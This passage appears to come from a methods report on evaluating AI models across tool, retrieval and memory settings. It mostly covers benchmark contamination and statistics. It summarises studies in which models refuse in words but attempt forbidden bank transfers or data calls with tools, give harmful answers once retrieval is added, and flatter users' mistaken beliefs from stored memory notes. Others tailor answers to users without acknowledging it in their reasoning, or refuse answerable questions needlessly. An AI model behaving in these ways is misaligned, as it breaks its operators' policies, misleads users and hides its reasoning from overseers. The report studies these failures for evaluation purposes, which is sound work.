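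The effect of full context depended on the answering model.

| Answering model | Questions | Plain retrieval, MiniLM (%) | Full context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7 | 14.0 |

With the full history in its prompt, Claude Sonnet refused 188 of 300 questions, stating that the information wasn't there. Asked for the name of a Spotify playlist, it replied, "I don't have any information about playlists you've created on Spotify." It named the playlist correctly when it received only the retrieved passages. Cutting the history to about 47,000 tokens raised its accuracy from 14% to 38%, but on a smaller set of 100 questions. Plain retrieval also scored higher on that set (61.0%, compared with 44.7% on the 300), so the questions were easier and the shorter history explains only part of the gain.

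The uneven samples also distort the comparison between the model's own notes and plain retrieval. The notes were probably about 18 points behind on comparable questions, although the reported gap is only 5.2 points. Their score of 42.0% covers only the first 100 questions, and 70 of these concern something the user said in a single session, which is one of the easier types. Weighting plain retrieval's scores to match that mix gives about 60%. Anyone comparing two scores from the *MemDelta* results should first check that they cover the same questions.

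Wang is the study's only author, and nobody has checked a sample of the automatic grading by hand. The conversations are synthetic and the models are old. The finding most likely to hold for newer systems is that a study which doesn't name its embedding models can't show that its memory design caused the gain.

### Test answers in a frozen memory

A fixed memory removes the effect of question order during the test and gives every system the same information. If that information includes the answers, however, the benchmark measures only how well a system can read them from memory.

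The advantage also doesn't cancel out when every system has the same contaminated memory. Suppose system A can answer 60% of 100 questions unaided and system B can answer 50%, and the frozen memory contains the answers to 50 of the questions. A finds a stored answer 50% of the time and B finds it 90% of the time, and each answers unaided when the search fails. A now scores 70% and B scores 72.5%, so B overtakes A because it is better at finding leaked answers.

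MemGovern, one of the systems that Xu and colleagues tested, uses a fixed collection of notes written from GitHub discussions and repairs. The agent never writes to the collection, so it is identical for every task and every run. But their audit found that some notes overlapped with the discussions behind the benchmark's tasks and with details of the repairs. MemGovern scored only 0.4 points above the baseline, so the overlap evidently raised the total score very little. It might raise the score much more on another benchmark or with another model.

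The same problem arises when a system takes a test with feedback, the evaluator freezes its memory, and the system takes the test again. Freezing prevents further learning but preserves what the memory already holds about the questions. The evaluator has to either rebuild the memory without any material from the test or use new questions. Deleting only the entries that state the answers may not be enough.

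### Deleting facts to find where answers come from

A Limited Memory Language Model is trained to look up facts in a database so that its weights store as few of them as possible. In principle, an operator could make such a model forget a fact by deleting its database entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing its database. Each fact has three parts, such as "Geri Halliwell, famous for, Spice Girls". The model answered every question under three conditions.

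| Condition | Fact in the database | Lookups | Where a right answer can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | Yes | On | The entry, other entries or the weights |
| DEL-ON | No | On | Other entries or the weights |
| DEL-OFF | No | Off | The weights |

For each fact *f*, two quantities separate the sources:

- Leakage from the weights: *L*(*f*) = 1 if the DEL-OFF answer is right, and 0 otherwise
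- Recovery by retrieval: *R*(*f*) = 1 if the DEL-ON answer is right and the DEL-OFF answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise

A plain before-and-after test would compare FULL with DEL-ON. It would show that the model could still answer some questions after the deletion, but not whether the answers came from the weights or the database.

Raeesi and Roed made 12,228 such comparisons, using 13 databases and six ways of wording each question. They deleted each fact together with every entry that stated it under another name. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With lookups on, it still gave the deleted answer for 0.7% of facts in its original database and for 13.6% in databases to which they had added related entries. In one case, they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the search found another entry giving the city as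 the seat of the US government, and the model answered correctly.

The 0.11% figure may understate what the weights contain, because a model that has learned to look facts up may do badly without lookups even on facts it could otherwise produce. The search settings probably increased recovery through retrieval, since the system used the closest remaining entry even when it was a poor match. The audit covers one small model of 382 million parameters, and the databases with added entries held only 100 to 240 facts each.

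An evaluator can use the same three conditions on any system whose memory can be edited and switched off. Most models have far more knowledge in their weights than this one, so they will answer many more questions correctly in the DEL-OFF condition. The DEL-ON condition is the important one for a contaminated memory. If DEL-ON accuracy on the affected questions is well above DEL-OFF accuracy, other entries are still raising it, and the evaluator has to find out whether those entries are legitimate evidence or paraphrases of the test answers.

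## Testing refusals and honesty under different settings

Refusal rates and honesty scores also depend on the configuration. A model that declines a request in a plain chat may carry it out once it has a tool. A model that corrects a mistake made by a user it knows nothing about may agree with the same mistake when the user's opinions are in its memory.

Adding a tool can change a model's behavior by supplying new information, making an action possible, or changing how the prompt looks. In tests by Paturi and colleagues, irrelevant tools led models to give fewer correct answers, mostly by changing how the prompt looked. The right remedy depends on the cause. Filtering a document collection, for example, won't stop a model from misusing a payment tool.

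### Refusing in words, acting with tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, put two open models in charge of a simulated bank account. The policy forbids transferring more than $1,000 or splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. Each model received the same prompts and policy with no tools, with a working transfer tool, and with a tool that blocked prohibited transfers. The table covers only the runs with a tool and gives the percentage in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

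| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63 | 0 |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85 | 76 |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82 | 57 |
| Claims administrative authority | 44 | 26 |
| Claims an emergency | 12 | 18 |

These figures have no true no-tool baseline, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. The text-only runs instead measured whether the model's reply broke the policy. Llama's replies never did. Mistral's did in 18% of the arithmetic and emergency runs, although the paper's abstract states that both models complied perfectly. Llama's perfect record in text did not predict its behavior with a tool, but the results don't show that the ability to act caused the difference, since adding the tool also changed the prompt.

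Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking hides much of the problem, because Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the arithmetic runs but completed them in only 41%. This gap may only reflect the use of the blocking tool in half of those 100 runs. If Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 41 of the 50 runs with each tool, 82% of all runs would contain an attempt and 41% would contain a completed transfer.

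Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, scored models' words and actions separately in the same run. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and law, and asked for forbidden things, such as confidential records. They used fixed rules to check the tool calls and pattern matching to detect a refusal in the final reply. The table shows the percentage of runs without a forbidden call under three system prompts.

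| Model | Neutral | Urges caution | Urges tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The tools were the same in every column, so GPT-5.2's increase from 16% to 73% came from a few sentences in the prompt. The study had no runs without tools, so it can't measure the effect of adding them.

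When the prompt urged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs, but in 211 of those it had also attempted a forbidden call. Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because the study judged refusal only from the reply written after all the calls. A model that fetched a file, saw that it was confidential and declined to share it would therefore be among the 211. Fetching the file still broke the rule, but an evaluator who read only the replies would have recorded just the refusal.

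Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools. Claude made no call in 74% of neutral runs, and each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24% of its runs with at least one call. But in most of these fields any call to a data tool was forbidden, so a proper refusal would make no call, and excluding runs without calls removes most of the successes. It would be better to check how often Claude calls the tools for legitimate requests, since a model that simply avoids tools would avoid them there too.

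The study also tested software that blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from tool results. The software had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, but it cut the share of runs in which personal data reached the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points. Attempted calls are a better measure of the model itself than leaks, which also depend on the product built around it.

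### Harmful questions and retrieved documents

Retrieval can change whether a model refuses, even when the model has no tools for taking actions. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five small open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They put the documents directly into the prompt, so search quality did not affect the results. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model correctly supplied the harmful answer.

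| Model | No documents | Random | Same topic, no answer | Contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 41.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 90.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

Three automatic classifiers separately labeled each reply, and a reply counted as unsafe if at least two labeled it unsafe. For every model, unsafe replies were most common when the documents contained the answer and least common with random documents. The harm is therefore mostly due to new information rather than to longer prompts alone. Qwen is a partial exception because it also gave more unsafe replies with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer than with no documents.

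The low scores with random documents don't necessarily reflect good conduct, because a model may reply that the documents don't cover the question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue for counting such replies separately from unwillingness to help. The safety ranking of the five models also changed. Qwen was third safest without documents and least safe with documents that contained the answer.

Models that run their own searches show a similar decline. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that the safest model it tested gave harmful replies to 1.9% of one set of requests without search and 11.2% as a search agent. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also found fewer refusals with retrieval, and adding safety instructions usually restored only some of them. The paper suggests that instructions such as "search the web" push a model towards completing the task. That would be an effect of the prompt's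 wording, but a search agent also gets new information, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the information.

### Claude in the app and through the API

Anthropic tests its models through the API without a system prompt and in the Claude app with a near-final version of the app's system prompt. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the table, a harmless reply is one that did not help with a harmful request, and a needless refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request on a sensitive subject. All figures are percentages.

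| Model | Harmless, API | Harmless, app | Needless refusals, API | Needless refusals, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 | 98.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46 | 98.79 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Opus 5's failure rate on harmful requests fell from 3.66% through the API to 1.46% in the app, while its needless refusals rose about fivefold from a very low rate. The model with the best harmless rate also changed, from Opus 4.8 through the API to Sonnet 5 in the app.

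Anthropic credits the app's better results to the safety instructions in its prompt. They probably helped, but the app always uses extended reasoning, while the API figure for Opus 5 combines runs with and without it. Running the app's prompt through the API, with reasoning on and then off, would separate the two effects.

The difference can be larger in long conversations. Opus 5 scored 100% on single harmful requests about child safety, both through the API and in the app. In conversations where a simulated user gradually steered towards harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in 86% of cases through the API and 99% in the app.

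The API result describes the model without instructions, so it is the better starting point for developers who will write their own prompt. The app result is closer to what consumers get, though it leaves out the monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. A model with a weak API score may still give app users safe replies because of the app's protections, so a strong app score doesn't show that the model would be safe without them. Anthropic likewise ran its cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off to measure the underlying model. The public version, Fable 5.1, falls back to Opus 4.8 as Fable 5 does, so Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 perform almost the same on those tests.

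### Factual errors

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether search makes a model more honest, because a model can also decline to answer. Suppose that without search, a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. With search, it gets 70 right and 25 wrong, and declines 5. Its accuracy rises by 20 points, but it gives 2.5 times as many wrong answers. Similarly, Anthropic found Opus 5 more accurate than Opus 4.8 overall but slightly more likely to make up facts.

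Search doesn't reliably reduce errors in recent models. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, search did not make GPT-5.5's descriptions more factual. GPT-5.4 was less accurate on SimpleQA with search than without it, but that could mean either that it made more false claims or that it declined to answer more often.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on what the search returns. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also gave their five models 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents and 82% to 92% with documents that contained the answer, but only 20% to 33% when the documents mixed limited evidence with distractors. An evaluator measuring honesty should therefore report right, wrong and declined answers separately for each setting, and include a condition that supplies the right document to show which errors remain.

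### When a tool contradicts the model

Suppose a model correctly answers, without tools, that the Morvay ferry made its last crossing in 1987, and a lookup tool then returns 1978. A model that always repeats the tool's answer will get this wrong, but it will score well on any test where the tool is always right.

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) control for this by choosing in advance whether the tool's answer is right. They first asked each model 542 factual questions without tools and required a best guess. They then asked again with a tool result already in place, either the verified answer or a plausible wrong one. The table gives percentages for four open models, averaged over three wordings of the instructions.

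| Model | Kept its correct answer against a wrong tool | Followed a correct tool after a wrong answer | Repeated the tool when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 |

The models followed the tool whether it was right or wrong. Two annotators read 120 replies that repeated a wrong result, and none of the replies mentioned any disagreement with the tool. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did only slightly better, keeping 21% of its correct answers. The ranking of the models changed with the wording, so the table is poor evidence that Llama is more independent than Qwen.

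Following the tool is often sensible, though. Llama-3.1-8B could answer about 30% of the questions on its own. If a tool is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the questions, it would be correct in about 95% of the conflicts where either the model or the tool is right. Some of the correct answers that the models gave up were probably also guesses with little to support them. *MemToC* shows that these models can't tell good results from bad ones, but whether a product should defer less to its tools depends on how reliable they are.

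Varlamov and colleagues also tested whether presentation matters by giving models the same value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result. Qwen then repeated wrong values 35 points less often and correct values 25 points less often. For Llama the drops were 11 and 12 points, so it became less likely to repeat any value, whether right or wrong. The other models showed no clear change. A test that uses passages may therefore understate how much some models defer to tools.

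Warnings also have drawbacks. Telling Llama that the tool might be unreliable raised the share of correct answers it kept by 13 percentage points, but Llama also followed correct tools 7 points less often and was 61 points less likely to decline to answer after a tool error. Reporting only the first result would make the warning look like an improvement.

### Cues that the model does not acknowledge

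Tool results can also influence a model's opinions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models acknowledge this influence in their written reasoning. Its evaluation, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 prompts with a cue about the user's preferences and 100 without. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling refugees, and the cue shows that the user is liberal or conservative. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool result. The researchers wrote the tool call themselves, so differences in call frequency can't affect the comparison.

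If *F* is the share of answers that match the cue and *V* is the share of those in which the reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer, the rate of unacknowledged tailoring is

*U* = *F* × (1 − *V*)

With *F* at 50%, for example, lowering *V* from 60% to 20% raises *U* from 20% to 40%. All 15 open models acknowledged tailoring less often when the cue came through a tool, and *U* was 3 to 21 points higher. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the reasoning and the answers. A second judge gave higher values of *V* but reproduced the main pattern.

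An answer can match the cue without being caused by it. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that took sides at random would match about half the time. The average match rates were 43% to 58%. If cues in tool results have less influence, more of the matches there will be coincidences, and the model will have no influence to acknowledge in those cases. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue. Counting how often the answer switches sides when the cue does would be a stronger check.

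Asking models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unacknowledged tailoring between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, the main reason was that unacknowledged tailoring to the user's message increased. An evaluator should therefore report the rates for tool results and user messages as well as the gap.

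### Stored memories and flattery

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer for the user's mistaken one. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked the model a related question under five conditions: with no history, with the full conversation, and with notes from each of three commercial memory systems. Each conversation had an isolated memory store. The table shows GPT-5.2's results in percent. The flattery rate covers only questions the model answered correctly with no history.

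| Condition | Flattery, science and medicine | Flattery, moral questions | Accuracy, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history, repeated | 1.3 | 1.0 | 94.8 |
| Full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 | 89.7 |
| Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 | 55.7 |
| MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 | 62.3 |
| Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 | 78.6 |

The first row shows how often answers change by chance. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The 41.2% for GPT-5.2 was measured with Mem0, so it isn't a flattery rate for the model in general and doesn't predict how ChatGPT will behave with OpenAI's own memory.

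The notes seem to do harm because they keep the user's claim and lose the rest of the conversation. When the assistant had pushed back against the misconception instead of supporting it, flattery with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but with Mem0 it barely changed (43.7% to 42.1%). When the user had also admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. When the user had been right, the stored notes corrected 72% to 87% of the model's wrong answers on moral questions. These results look more like a general tendency to follow whatever is in the notes than a tendency to please the user.

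Bensal and colleagues varied the content of the notes and their presentation separately to find out which was responsible for the increase in flattery. On science and medicine, using the notes in place of the conversation multiplied flattery by 2.38 on average, and using the memory system's prompt template multiplied it by 1.84. On moral questions, the factors were 1.55 and 1.31. Content and presentation both contributed, so an evaluator comparing two memory systems should use the same template for each.

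User profiles need similar variety. *PersistBench* (2026) separates memories of a user's beliefs, memories tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise, because one kind may lead a model to agree with the user when another does not. Its memories all contain extreme or clearly false views, so they are useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often ordinary users would encounter those failures.

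### Controls for the three explanations

These controls help an evaluator find out why a tool changed a model's conduct.

| Possible cause | Control | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Use a supplied-report condition | Conduct changes although the model can call nothing, and irrelevant text of the same length has no such effect |
| An action becomes possible | Offer the same tool twice, described once as carrying out the action and once as drafting it for a person to approve | Forbidden calls are more common when the tool acts |
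| The prompt looks different | Offer a tool that can't perform the forbidden action, or move the same text between the user's message and a tool result | Conduct changes although the information and the forbidden action are the same |

In the simulated bank, the evaluator would add a version of the transfer tool that only prepares a payment form. If Llama still requested forbidden transfers in 82% of the arithmetic runs, its ability to move money could hardly explain those requests. If the rate fell to 10%, that ability would probably explain the higher rate. Requests to either version are tool calls, so the evaluator can score them by the same rule, which wasn't possible with the text-only runs.

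The drafting control works only if the model believes the description. A model that suspects a test may treat both tools as harmless and give the same result for each. The evaluator should check the reasoning for signs of suspicion and report how common they are under each description, because a single overall figure can hide differences. In FACE-Eval, Kimi K2.6 showed awareness of being tested in 14.1% of runs when the user's message contained an explicit cue, and such awareness was generally rarer when the cue came through a tool.

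## Planning the runs and normalising the scores

Each control adds a configuration that must be run on every question. An evaluator therefore needs to decide before the first run which comparisons matter and how many questions they require. In an invented example, systems A and B answer the same 400 questions in both a tool-closed and a tool-open regime. Scores are in percent.

| | Tool-closed | Tool-open | Regime gain |
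|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| System B | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| Like-for-like difference | 20 | 5 | −15 (interaction) |

### Running the grid

In the example, running each question three times for each system and regime takes 4,800 runs (2 systems × 2 regimes × 400 questions × 3). The evaluator should shuffle the order of the runs so that slow servers and provider updates affect every combination of system and regime about equally. In tests of accumulated memory, the tasks have to stay in sequence, so the evaluator shuffles whole sequences instead.

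Every system within a regime should have the same limits on tool calls, tokens and time, and evaluators should run a pilot to check that these limits are high enough. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, with a limit of one hour per run. With one Qwen model, the ZeroClaw harness hit that limit in 50 of its 96 runs on clinical calculations.

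On the two kinds of task that required a written answer, harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answer was. In eight of ten comparisons, scores varied by 2 to 6 points on the questions that every harness answered, while the share of runs with an answer varied by up to 54 points. An evaluator should count unfinished runs as wrong and report how many there were. Dropping unfinished runs would reward a system that fails to finish the hard questions.

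### Full and partial factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of settings. With *k* on/off settings, it needs 2^*k* configurations, so tools, retrieval and memory need eight. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on 100 questions, which takes 3,200 answers for one pass by one model. Liu repeated only 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds.

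In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. They used a three-factor design, varying whether the model had error messages from the Lean compiler, a search for existing definitions, and drafts from a specialised translation model. The instructions stayed the same apart from the list of tools. The table gives the percentage of translations that compiled and that two judge models accepted as faithful.

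| Search | Translator | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| Off | On | 24.50 | 58.75 |
| On | Off | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| On | On | 36.00 | 60.50 |

A factor's main effect is the average change from switching it on, across all settings of the other factors. Compiler feedback added 32.3 points, search 6.8 and the translator 0.9. Search interacts with compiler feedback, which its average doesn't show. It added 12.4 points without compiler feedback and only 1.2 with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the compiler's error messages supply much of the same information as search.

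The design's one flaw is that with every tool off, the model wrote a single reply instead of working in a loop, so adding the first tool also added the loop. But the interaction between search and compiler feedback does not depend on that configuration. With the translator on throughout, search still added 11.5 points without compiler feedback and 1.75 with it.

A study with fewer runs might start with all three tools and remove one at a time. Removing search would lower the score by 1.75 points, and the researchers might conclude that search hardly matters. If they instead started with no tools and added one at a time, adding search would raise the score by 13.25 points. Both figures are correct for their starting points, but neither design alone could detect the interaction.

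A fractional factorial design runs a balanced part of the full set. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, calls half of the combinations a half-fraction and a quarter of them a quarter-fraction. One half-fraction of the Lean experiment has four configurations: each tool alone, and all three together. Someone who ran only these would estimate the translator's effect as

(24.50 + 60.50)/2 − (33.00 + 61.25)/2 = −4.6 points

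The other four configurations give +6.5 points. The estimates disagree because, in the first four, the translator is on only when search and compiler feedback are both on or both off. Its estimate therefore includes half of the interaction between those two tools, and 0.9 − 5.6 is about −4.6. In the other four, the same 5.6 points are added instead of subtracted. An evaluator could not detect the problem from either set of four results alone.

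The extreme case is a complete confound, such as a comparison between a product with both search and memory and one with neither.

Partial designs are useful for screening a long list of settings before testing the important ones fully. Tools, retrieval and memory often supply the same information, so they are likely to interact, and all eight configurations are usually worth running.

### Error bars for the interaction

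If the four scores in the invented example were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be

SE = √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 400] = 0.048

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 9.4 points, so the interaction is somewhere between about −24 and −6. But the scores aren't independent, because both systems answered the same questions in both regimes. A better calculation starts with each question *i*, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

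*d*ᵢ = (A open − B open) − (A closed − B closed)

If A is right both times and B is right only with tools, *d*ᵢ is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1. The average of the 400 values is the interaction, and the margin is 1.96 × (standard deviation of *d*) / √400. Suppose the values come out like this:

| Value of *d* | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5 | 97 | 253 | 43 | 2 |

The values add up to −60, so their average is −0.15, the same −15 points as before. Their standard deviation is 0.63, so the margin is 6.2 points. With the independent calculation, a margin that small would require about 920 questions.

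The margin narrows because some questions are hard for both systems or in both regimes, and subtracting the scores cancels that shared difficulty. If correctness were independent across the four combinations of system and regime, the margin would return to 9.4 points.

Pairing also matters for ordinary like-for-like differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured its effect for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models of similar accuracy was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule of thumb, A's five-point lead with tools has a margin of about 4.5 points, compared with 6.5 if the evaluator ignores the pairing, so the lead would be statistically significant only in the paired analysis.

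If the evaluator asks each of the 400 questions in five wordings, the sample size is still 400. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions. Here, a computer would draw 400 questions with replacement, keep all the answers to each one, recalculate the interaction, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. It describes a way to check the procedure by comparing two samples from the same model. If the procedure regularly finds a difference between them, its other results can't be trusted.

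### Repeated runs and sample size

A score is uncertain partly because the benchmark is one of many possible sets of questions, and partly because a model may answer the same question differently next time. Repeated runs reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. Wang illustrates this with models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
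|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing and averaging work well together because most of the uncertainty left in a paired comparison usually comes from variation in the models' answers, which averaging reduces. Wang's data come only from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the pattern may not hold for refusals or ratings.

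In the 400-question example, the variance of *d* is about 0.40. If 0.25 of that 0.40 comes from answers varying between runs of the same question, averaging four runs per question would reduce the margin from 6.2 to 4.5 points, but no number of repeats could bring it below 3.8. Running 1,600 questions once each would take the same number of runs and reduce the margin to 3.1 points, but someone would have to write the other 1,200 questions.

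Single runs can be badly misleading on small tests. Jarmak describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 after a single run, but by 0.0035 after three runs of each. Jarmak also cites a study of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which the score from a single pass through the benchmark could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero did not remove the variation.

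To choose a sample size, Jarmak recommends starting from the smallest difference that would change the decision and estimating the variance from a pilot. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is

*N* = 7.85 × (variance of *d*) / (effect)²

If the variance is 0.40, an evaluator needs about 1,250 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points. With 400 questions, the smallest interaction they have the same chance of detecting is about 9 points.

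Most agent benchmarks are far smaller. In *MedicalHarness*, the best harness's lead over the runner-up was statistically clear in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type. The other 18 results don't show that the harnesses were equally good. To show that they were, the evaluator would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 3 points in either direction, and find that the whole interval for the difference in scores lies within that range.

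### Splitting the variation between models and settings

A full grid with repeated runs also shows how much of the variation in scores goes with each factor. Wang and colleagues write the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *s* as

score = μ + α(*m*) + β(*h*) + γ(*m*, *h*) + ε(*m*, *h*, *s*)

Here μ is the overall average, α is the model's effect, β is the harness's effect, γ is their interaction, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. Squaring each part and summing over the grid gives its share of the total variation. On average across four kinds of medical task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%.

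The shares vary widely around these averages, depending on the kind of task. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and its interaction accounted for 40%. On clinical data workflows, where success was rare, repeated runs accounted for 40%, more than the model's 36%. The shares also depend on which models are in the grid. With all five models, changing the model mattered more than changing the harness on every kind of task, but with only three of them, the harness mattered more on the patient histories.

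*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also finds that the model usually matters more than the harness. Across its benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. However, Zhang and colleagues' paper on disclosing the harness cites swings of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on one coding benchmark. Both can be true because a harness that makes little difference on average can still greatly lower one model's score.

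In the 400-question example, the regime accounts for 59% of the variation between the four scores, the system for 30% and the interaction for 11%. A's lead falls by three quarters when the tools are switched on, even though the interaction's share is only 11%. Evaluators who report variance shares should therefore also report the scores.

### Differences from a reference model

Normalising means rescaling scores so that results from different conditions are easier to compare. The simplest method subtracts the score of a reference model in the same regime:

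*R*(*m*, *r*) = *S*(*m*, *r*) − *S*(reference, *r*)

Suppose model C scores 50% tool-closed and 60% tool-open. A is then 10 points above C in both regimes, while B is 10 points below C tool-closed and 5 points above it tool-open. Comparing models with C is useful when two laboratories have tested different models on different samples of questions but both have tested C under the same settings. Subtracting C's score removes much of the effect of one sample being harder than the other, provided that harder questions lower every model's score by about the same amount.

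The method assumes that the reference is a stable benchmark for the others, which may not hold when tools are added. If the reference scored 50% closed and 75% open, while A scored 60% and 70%, A would fall from 10 points above the reference to 5 below. Tools would seem to have made A worse, even though its own score rose by 10 points. Any error in the reference's score also affects every comparison. When A and B have answered the same questions, comparing them directly is more precise.

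### Standardised scores

A standardised score measures how far a model is from the average of the models tested, in standard deviations:

*z*(*m*, *r*) = [*S*(*m*, *r*) − average in *r*] / (standard deviation in *r*)

This puts benchmarks with different spreads on a common scale, so a benchmark with scores from 10% to 90% doesn't dominate one with scores from 40% to 50%. But the result depends on which models the evaluator included. The table gives the gap between A and B in standard deviations for three sets of models. Model D is weak, scoring 10% closed and 15% open.

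| Models in the set | Gap, tool-closed | Gap, tool-open |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A, B and C | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| A, B and D | 0.97 | 0.20 |

With only two models, the gap between their standardised scores is always two standard deviations, so the interaction disappears. Adding D brings A's and B's scores much closer together, although neither model has changed. Standardised scores are safe only within a fixed set of models, and an evaluator who adds a model later has to recalculate every score.

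### Gain as a share of remaining headroom

A gained less from tools than B did, but A also had fewer wrong answers left to correct. Dividing the regime gain by the room for improvement allows for this:

*H*(*m*) = [*S*(*m*, open) − *S*(*m*, closed)] / [100 − *S*(*m*, closed)]

A gained 10 of a possible 40 points (25%) and B gained 25 of a possible 60 (41.7%), so B still benefits more. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.8 likewise benefits more than Claude Mythos 5. Tools recovered 16.1% of the headroom for Opus 4.8 and 13.4% for Mythos 5, so Mythos 5's higher starting score explains only part of the difference in their gains.

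Raw gains and headroom shares can also rank models differently. A model that improves from 90% to 95% gains 5 points, which is half of its headroom, while one that improves from 40% to 60% gains 20 points, which is a third of its headroom. The plan should specify which measure to use, because an evaluator who picks it after seeing the results can choose which model ranks higher.

The ratio becomes unstable near the ceiling. Suppose a model gets 392 of the 400 questions right without tools and 396 with them, because tools correct six of its eight wrong answers and spoil two right ones. Its headroom share is 50%, with a 95% margin of about 49 points. Two more mistakes with tools would cut that share to 25%, but would cut A's only from 25% to 23.75%. If a model scores 100% without tools, the share is undefined.

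Errors in the answer key make this worse. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a perfect model would score about 95%, so a model that already scores 94% has almost no real headroom.

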